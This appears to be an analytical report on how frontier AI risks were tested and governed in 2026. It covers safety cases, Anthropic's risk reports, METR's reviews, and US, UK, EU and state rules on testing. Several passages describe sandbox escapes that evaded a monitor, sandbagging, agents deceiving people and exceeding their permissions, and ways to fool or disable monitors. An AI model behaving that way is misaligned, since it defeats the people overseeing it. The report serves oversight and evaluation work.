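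AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. This measures ability rather than propensity, since the models were following instructions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of the runs they attempted. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how readable their models' reasoning is, so that outsiders can track its decline.

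A model that recognises tests could also deliberately fail the capability tests described earlier, which researchers call sandbagging. An early version of Mythos Preview did something similar when it obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't look too accurate. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. Extra training on the task may bring out an ability the model was holding back.

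## Written risk arguments and outside reviews of them

The results of capability tests, trials with people, attacks on safeguards and tests of behavior have no common unit. Heron's makers may know that their model solves 22 of 40 hacking tasks, that a red team gets past its filter in 6% of attempts and that it misbehaves in 1% of simulated jobs, but they can't add these figures up to get the overall risk. Someone has to argue from the results to a conclusion about the risk. Companies increasingly write this argument down, which lets other people check it for mistakes.

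### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades. The writer starts with a main claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps splitting those until evidence can support each one directly.

Suppose Heron's makers want the model to write code on their own servers and need to show that it won't commit sabotage. They could argue that Heron can't do serious damage unnoticed, that it has no tendency to try, or that their monitoring would catch an attempt. Capability tests provide evidence about the first claim, tests of conduct about the second, and staged attacks about the third.

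If any one of these three arguments would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, all three fail only 0.1% of the time, provided they fail independently. They may not, because a Heron that could hide its intentions might pass the conduct tests and get past the monitors for the same reason. A conclusion that needs every claim to hold is much less secure. Five independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true are all true only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A reviewer therefore has to check how the claims depend on each other as well as the evidence for each one.

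A safety case argues for a conclusion, and its writers usually work for the company that wants to use the model. A risk report instead estimates how much risk the company's models pose at a given date. The two overlap in practice because the company still has to argue for its estimate. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the first full report in February 2026, under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

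### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers three catastrophic risks as they stood on July 15: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section deals mainly with Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release Model 2.

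Anthropic is concerned that a model could use its access within an organisation to undermine the organisation's systems or decisions, and so make a later disaster more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could quietly put less effort into safety research, hide a flaw in code to help a future model, copy its own weights to an outside computer, or interfere with decisions in a major government.

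In simplified form, the argument treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nobody stopped it × chance that nobody stops it

One small factor is enough to make the product small. Anthropic applies this to misalignment it already knows about and to two kinds it might have missed. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. The argument makes eight claims:

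| | Anthropic's claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | Capability tests, and judgement about what they could miss |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misconduct, and judgement about how serious it is |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests |
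| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, with more judgement |
| 5 | The company would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Tests of monitoring, and assumptions about how a model would act |
| 6 | It is somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | Mostly judgement |
| 7 | The list of dangers is sufficient | Judgement |
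| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | Judgement about how hard this would be and who would want to do it |

Claim 1 matters most because several others depend on it. Anthropic hasn't seen its models scheming, and it counts this as evidence that they don't. That is reasonable only if it would probably have noticed. Suppose Heron's makers initially think there is a 10% chance that the model is pervasively misaligned, and it then passes all their tests. Suppose also that a well-behaved model would always pass. If the tests would expose a misaligned Heron 90% of the time, the makers should lower their estimate to about 1%. If Heron is good at hiding and the tests would expose it only 20% of the time, they should lower it only to about 8%.

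Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was not subtle. Anthropic also considers it somewhat unlikely that its actual training produced such a tendency without leaving signs. Finally, its alignment tests found no sign of one. From each argument alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining them is valid to the extent that the arguments are independent, but the first and the last both assume that a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs. Anthropic itself lists two of the resulting weaknesses: models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it thinks.

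For damage that can be undone, Claim 5 relies on four steps. A model trying to do harm would probably make many attempts, many of them would be monitored, the monitors would detect at least one, and the company would then act. If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A model that tried only once would be caught 30% of the time. The 97% is also too optimistic, because a trick that fools a monitor once may well fool it all ten times. Anthropic makes a separate argument about damage that can't be undone, such as a model copying its weights out of the company, where a single success could be enough.

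Claims 7 and 8 together take up about three pages, compared with about twelve for Claim 3. This may not be a fault, since no test can show that a list of dangers is complete, and a longer discussion might only look more thorough. But the overall conclusion needs both claims, so it rests partly on Anthropic's staff not having missed anything important.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. The review could catch logical errors, but it is weak evidence about the main question, since a model that could deceive its overseers could also write a reassuring review.

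### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as very low. In April it kept that rating for Mythos Preview but described the risk as higher than for previous models, and warned that it would need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to low after incidents described in a later section, but added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The ratings have no numbers attached, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold.

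Some of the information behind the August rating was incomplete or had become less useful. When the report came out, Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 acted against real organisations. Axios also quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The company therefore has to rely more on staff opinion and indirect measures.

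Risk reports can also contain admissions that weaken the company's own argument. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, points out two. The first is that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training "quite a lot", in Mowshowitz's words, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The second is a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Both are relevant to Claim 5, because monitoring can't catch problems in activity it doesn't cover, and it relies partly on models' reasoning being honest.

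### What METR found when it reviewed the arguments

METR began reviewing these documents with the 2025 pilot. It received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of alignment test data and the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy in Claude Opus 4 (METR, 2025). In March 2026 it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then Anthropic's revised version (METR, 2026).

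METR's next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research was very low. Its argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all actually given the same answer, it would still be plausible that about one in six of all employees disagreed. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

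Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. So the conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's argument hadn't established it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) came to a similar verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently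 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low affects whether that conclusion will hold for future models. More capable models might remain safe if the risk is low because models are well behaved or closely watched. But if it is low because models lack ability, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model, and companies are working hardest to improve abilities.

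METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered automated research and was based on much deeper access. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be reached before the danger becomes serious. Crossing it without noticing is still a failure, since the company loses time it had meant to use to prepare.

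METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how close the company was to that threshold, which is roughly twice the rate of progress it would have made without AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

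These figures help explain the word "plausible". If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI alone raised the rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The estimate also describes October, while the August report described mid-July. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed already.

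Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The non-public data on unreleased models don't fit that account. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether they would interpret that evidence as METR did.

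### Assessing a company instead of a model

The reviews of Anthropic's reports start from the company's own argument. In early 2026 METR tried making its own assessment instead, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report.

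The assessment asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- Means. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. One of METR's eight open-ended challenges was to hack METR's own infrastructure.
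- Motive. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It relied mostly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to the staged tests of conduct described in the previous section.
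- Opportunity. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

The experiment at Anthropic is encouraging only if models need written reasoning to solve hard problems. Models at the time did, so a model planning the same attack would have had to write notes that monitors could read. AISI's December findings on models that reason without writing suggest that this protection is getting weaker.

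METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

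Assessing a company also covers models it uses only internally, such as Model 2, which would have had no launch to prompt a review. It also covers the company's monitoring and security, which can fail even if the model passes every test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights an example in the August report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Testers attacking the public product's filters wouldn't have found this.

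A periodic assessment can also go out of date. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on May 19, two months after the period it describes. METR's reviews of the August report came out 97 and 113 days after July 15, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. Tests before each launch are still needed, if only to check whether a new model differs enough to invalidate the last assessment. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. It reported that their monitoring varied in quality, which doesn't help a customer who wants to know which company's monitoring was poor.

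### What outside evaluators get, and what they give up

In January 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of evaluator access that separates access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access extends to the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between. A review's conclusions should be no stronger than the evaluator's access supports, just as OpenAI's May 2026 playbook ties a test to a defined adversary.

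METR's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 shows why information can matter more than testing. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the results did not let it set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on known trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information and background trends, and ran only a few tests of its own.

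The terms of four of METR's projects differed considerably:

| Work by METR | What METR received | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | Strongest internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information from four companies | Redact or anonymise their own non-public information, or leave silently, but not veto the public report |
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit the text |
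| Misalignment review, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Research acceleration study, November 5, 2026 | Internal data on training and computing, model scores, forecasts and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

A veto can matter even if the company never uses it. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But readers can't see blocked reviews, so if companies veto the most damaging ones, the published reviews will look better than the full set, even if every sentence in them is accurate. The Frontier Risk Report could have been skewed in the same way, because any company could have left at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR had agreed not to announce the departure.

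The November terms were better in one respect, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. But the deeper access also gave Anthropic more to redact. The October reviewers saw much less, though readers could see everything they wrote.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing and "employee-like" access. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before that announcement and did not have the access it describes. Embedded evaluators could investigate an odd result for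 weeks, as the researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitors did, while visiting evaluators mostly see what the company thought to send them.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and answers the title's question "No." Part of the argument rests on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

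METR did the Mythos 5.1 assessment without pay, and Gyges reports that METR refuses cash from AI companies for its work. But it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for that programme, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 pilot report that METR reviewed.

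Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 staff compared with Anthropic's thousands, and that it has no authority. Unlike a bank, which can't expel its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access.

METR concedes much of this. The Frontier Risk Report states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relationships with the companies, which affected its decision to offer a silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. It still stands by its conclusions.

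METR appears from its published work to review Anthropic independently. It has called one of the company's arguments inadequate and another far from adequate, and has suggested that the company crossed a threshold without recognising it. But METR also agreed in all three of those reviews that the risk was low or very low. A sceptic could suspect that METR is unwilling to publish a harsher conclusion, but an honest reviewer would also agree if the risk really was low. We can't tell from the reviews alone which explanation is right. METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement because they could damage its relationship with Anthropic.

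The best argument for voluntary access is that it has already given outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise have had, such as how easily a person could disable Anthropic's monitors. Voluntary access can help even before the evaluator has read anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while preparing transcripts to send to METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth case.

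Gyges's objections about social ties and funding could be addressed by using several evaluators with different backers and having an outside firm check for conflicts, as Gyges proposes for METR. METR's lack of authority is harder to fix by agreement with the company. A company that wanted to hide a serious problem could withhold the relevant data or end the arrangement, and METR could not stop it.

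## Government testing and the law

A government could give evaluators the authority that METR lacks by legally requiring companies to give them access to models. Britain and the United States run the best-known government testing bodies, but neither has done this, and their testers work by agreement with the companies. The European Union, China and three American states have laws that bind AI companies, but these laws mostly leave the testing to the companies.

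### AISI and CAISSI

AISI tests frontier models before and after release and publishes many of its results, including the jailbreak times and cyber range results described in earlier sections. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. Parliament would have to pass a law to change that.

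The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This is its third name in three years, and "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center also depends on agreements with companies, first with Anthropic and OpenAI and, since May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

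CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Five laboratory trials like Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, would use nearly all of it. CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days, and a replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also CAISSI's acting director.

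CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The public never had a right to these results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency. CAISSI still publishes advice on methods. In November it asked for comments by February 22 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

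Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It is too early to know who is right. As long as CAISSI publishes no results, outsiders would have trouble noticing if its findings changed.

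### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, which appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure for using it:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
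2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
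4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order adds that none of this authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be long before the public launch. If the makers of the invented model Heron plan to give it to hospital security teams on October 1 and to everyone on December 1, the government's review could begin on September 1 and would end two months before the public launch. The makers could also offer a single day of access, or none. The order sets no review period for a company that skips trusted partners and launches directly to the public. It also doesn't specify what happens if a model does alarmingly well on the benchmark.

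A month is long enough for many automated tests, since METR's time-horizon runs take a week or two. It is much too short for a laboratory trial with people, but the order doesn't call for one because it covers only cyber capabilities. Being able to help someone make a pathogen, or sabotaging its owner's research, would not make a model a covered frontier model. CAISI has only a supporting role, since under the order the lead agencies consult the Commerce Department through NIST and the NSA makes the decision on each model.

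The Congressional Research Service also points out that developers may decline to take part, that the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money and that federal computer systems would hold sensitive details about the strongest models, which could make those systems targets for attackers.

### A framework that nobody outside has read

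The agencies finished on time. Rozen (2026) reported on August 3, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that a White House official would not immediately describe the metrics or say how the government would report the results. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. On September 10, the framework was still not public, according to CBS News (2026).

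Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight. The first batch of records, 132 pages, arrived within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in it except the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

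Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework and a few related records, and reached an agreement with the government. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of the records it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports. The government did have to list what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list covers 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

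- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and carries the date July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May 24, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority;
- 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The emails begin on June 25, so even without their contents we can tell that officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. This fits a July CNBC report summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called participation voluntary.

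Protect Democracy's complaint is well supported where it concerns customers. There is weaker evidence that the government uses the framework to decide which models companies may release, and the order gives it no power to do so. But the ban on licensing limits only what agencies can do under that part of the order. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Companies may therefore not feel free to refuse a nominally voluntary review.

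Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much pressure the companies are under. Carvao thinks the case for early testing is defensible but warns that a safety review without a narrow scope and public rules can gradually become a licensing regime. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

### The dispute over British access

AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations without giving it to AISI. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request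 to the September 22 models, so the public apparently got them before AISI could run its usual tests.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relates two reasons that an unnamed senior official gave Politico for the request. The White House wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American companies. The official also said that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, the policy had allowed some British testing, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the request came while the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

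The first reason has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to share before its first users have repaired their own systems, and each additional tester is another place from which it could leak. But a second team finds weaknesses that the first misses. If the American and British testers each had a 70% chance of finding a serious weakness, and worked independently, at least one of them would find it 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). Testing in sequence keeps this benefit only if the company waits for both teams to finish before it launches.

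On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, measured between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. By December AISI was publishing results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

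The reversal left the companies free to share models again, but they are still not required to. A British law could require companies that sell in Britain to share them. Such a law might not have settled this dispute, because a company could then have faced a British demand for a model and an American request to withhold it.

### What the laws require

The main laws differ in whom they cover and how much they reveal. The table shows the position in December 2026.

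| Law | Who must test | Must outsiders test? | What the regulator gets | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Not under the Act; usually yes under the voluntary code | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
| California SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Large developers, by methods they set out themselves | No, but they must disclose how far they used outsiders | Serious incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
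| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers, by methods they set out themselves | No | Registration, serious incidents | Safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers, by methods they set out themselves | An annual independent audit from 2028 | Serious incidents | Safety framework |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers of services that could influence public opinion | No | A security assessment and a filing before launch | A list of services that have filed |

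The EU's AI Act goes furthest in regulating tests of the models themselves. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

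The code of practice describes how a developer can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Commission can require a developer to provide access to a model for evaluation, which it can carry out itself or assign to experts it appoints. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties apply only when a company places a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

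California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A developer must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. This makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own promises, but the law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

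New York's law is similar to California's but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers. If Heron's makers discovered a reportable incident on June 1, 2027, they would have to tell New York within 72 hours, by June 4, and California within 15 days, by June 16.

Whether an incident must be reported can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. California's definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If Heron broke into another company's computers during a test and nobody got hurt, its developer might not have to report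 the break-in to California.

Illinois has gone furthest of the three states in requiring outside checks. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a company did the tests it had promised and reported them accurately, but it can't examine each new model before release.

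The California and New York laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so a company with revenue of $400 million would avoid them even if it had the most capable model in the world. The EU's presumption depends on computing power and would probably cover that model. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a large company, though the bad publicity might.

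Of these jurisdictions, only China requires companies to file an assessment with the state before a general launch. Carvao notes that China's system is deeply tied to information control and state supervision. A model that never criticises the government but is very good at hacking could therefore pass the assessment.

The United States has no comparable federal law. According to the Associated Press, Trump asked leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. On October 9, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reports. This requirement would go further than the pact if the government can legally enforce it.

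### How much governments should publish

Some of the secrecy around government tests has an obvious purpose. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, contamination of training data would make the scores less meaningful, and attackers could use any tasks built on unrepaired flaws. Thieves seeking early access to a dangerous model could use a list of trusted partners to choose their targets. The government's stated reason for withholding the list is that it comes from companies' confidential customer lists.

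These reasons apply much less to the procedural rules. An attacker would gain little from knowing how a company applies for a review, how long the review lasts or whether anyone can appeal. The government argues that disclosing the withheld records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it can't separate out any part for release. This may be true of a threshold written into the framework, but it is hard to believe that it applies to all seven pages. Outsiders can't check, however, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by early November.

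Publication also helps people find mistakes or allow for them. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, it disclosed the router mistake, so readers knew to discount the models' success somewhat. If a classified benchmark had the same fault, the NSA might designate a model for the wrong reason, and no independent expert could object. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes bringing in research centres that already have security clearances, which would allow outside checks without publishing the benchmark.

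Trust is also a problem, because the government is not a neutral tester. According to the Congressional Research Service, in June Trump also directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore judges the hacking ability of models it may want to use. This doesn't show that its judgements are biased, but readers can't rule out bias when the criteria are secret. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, calls the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

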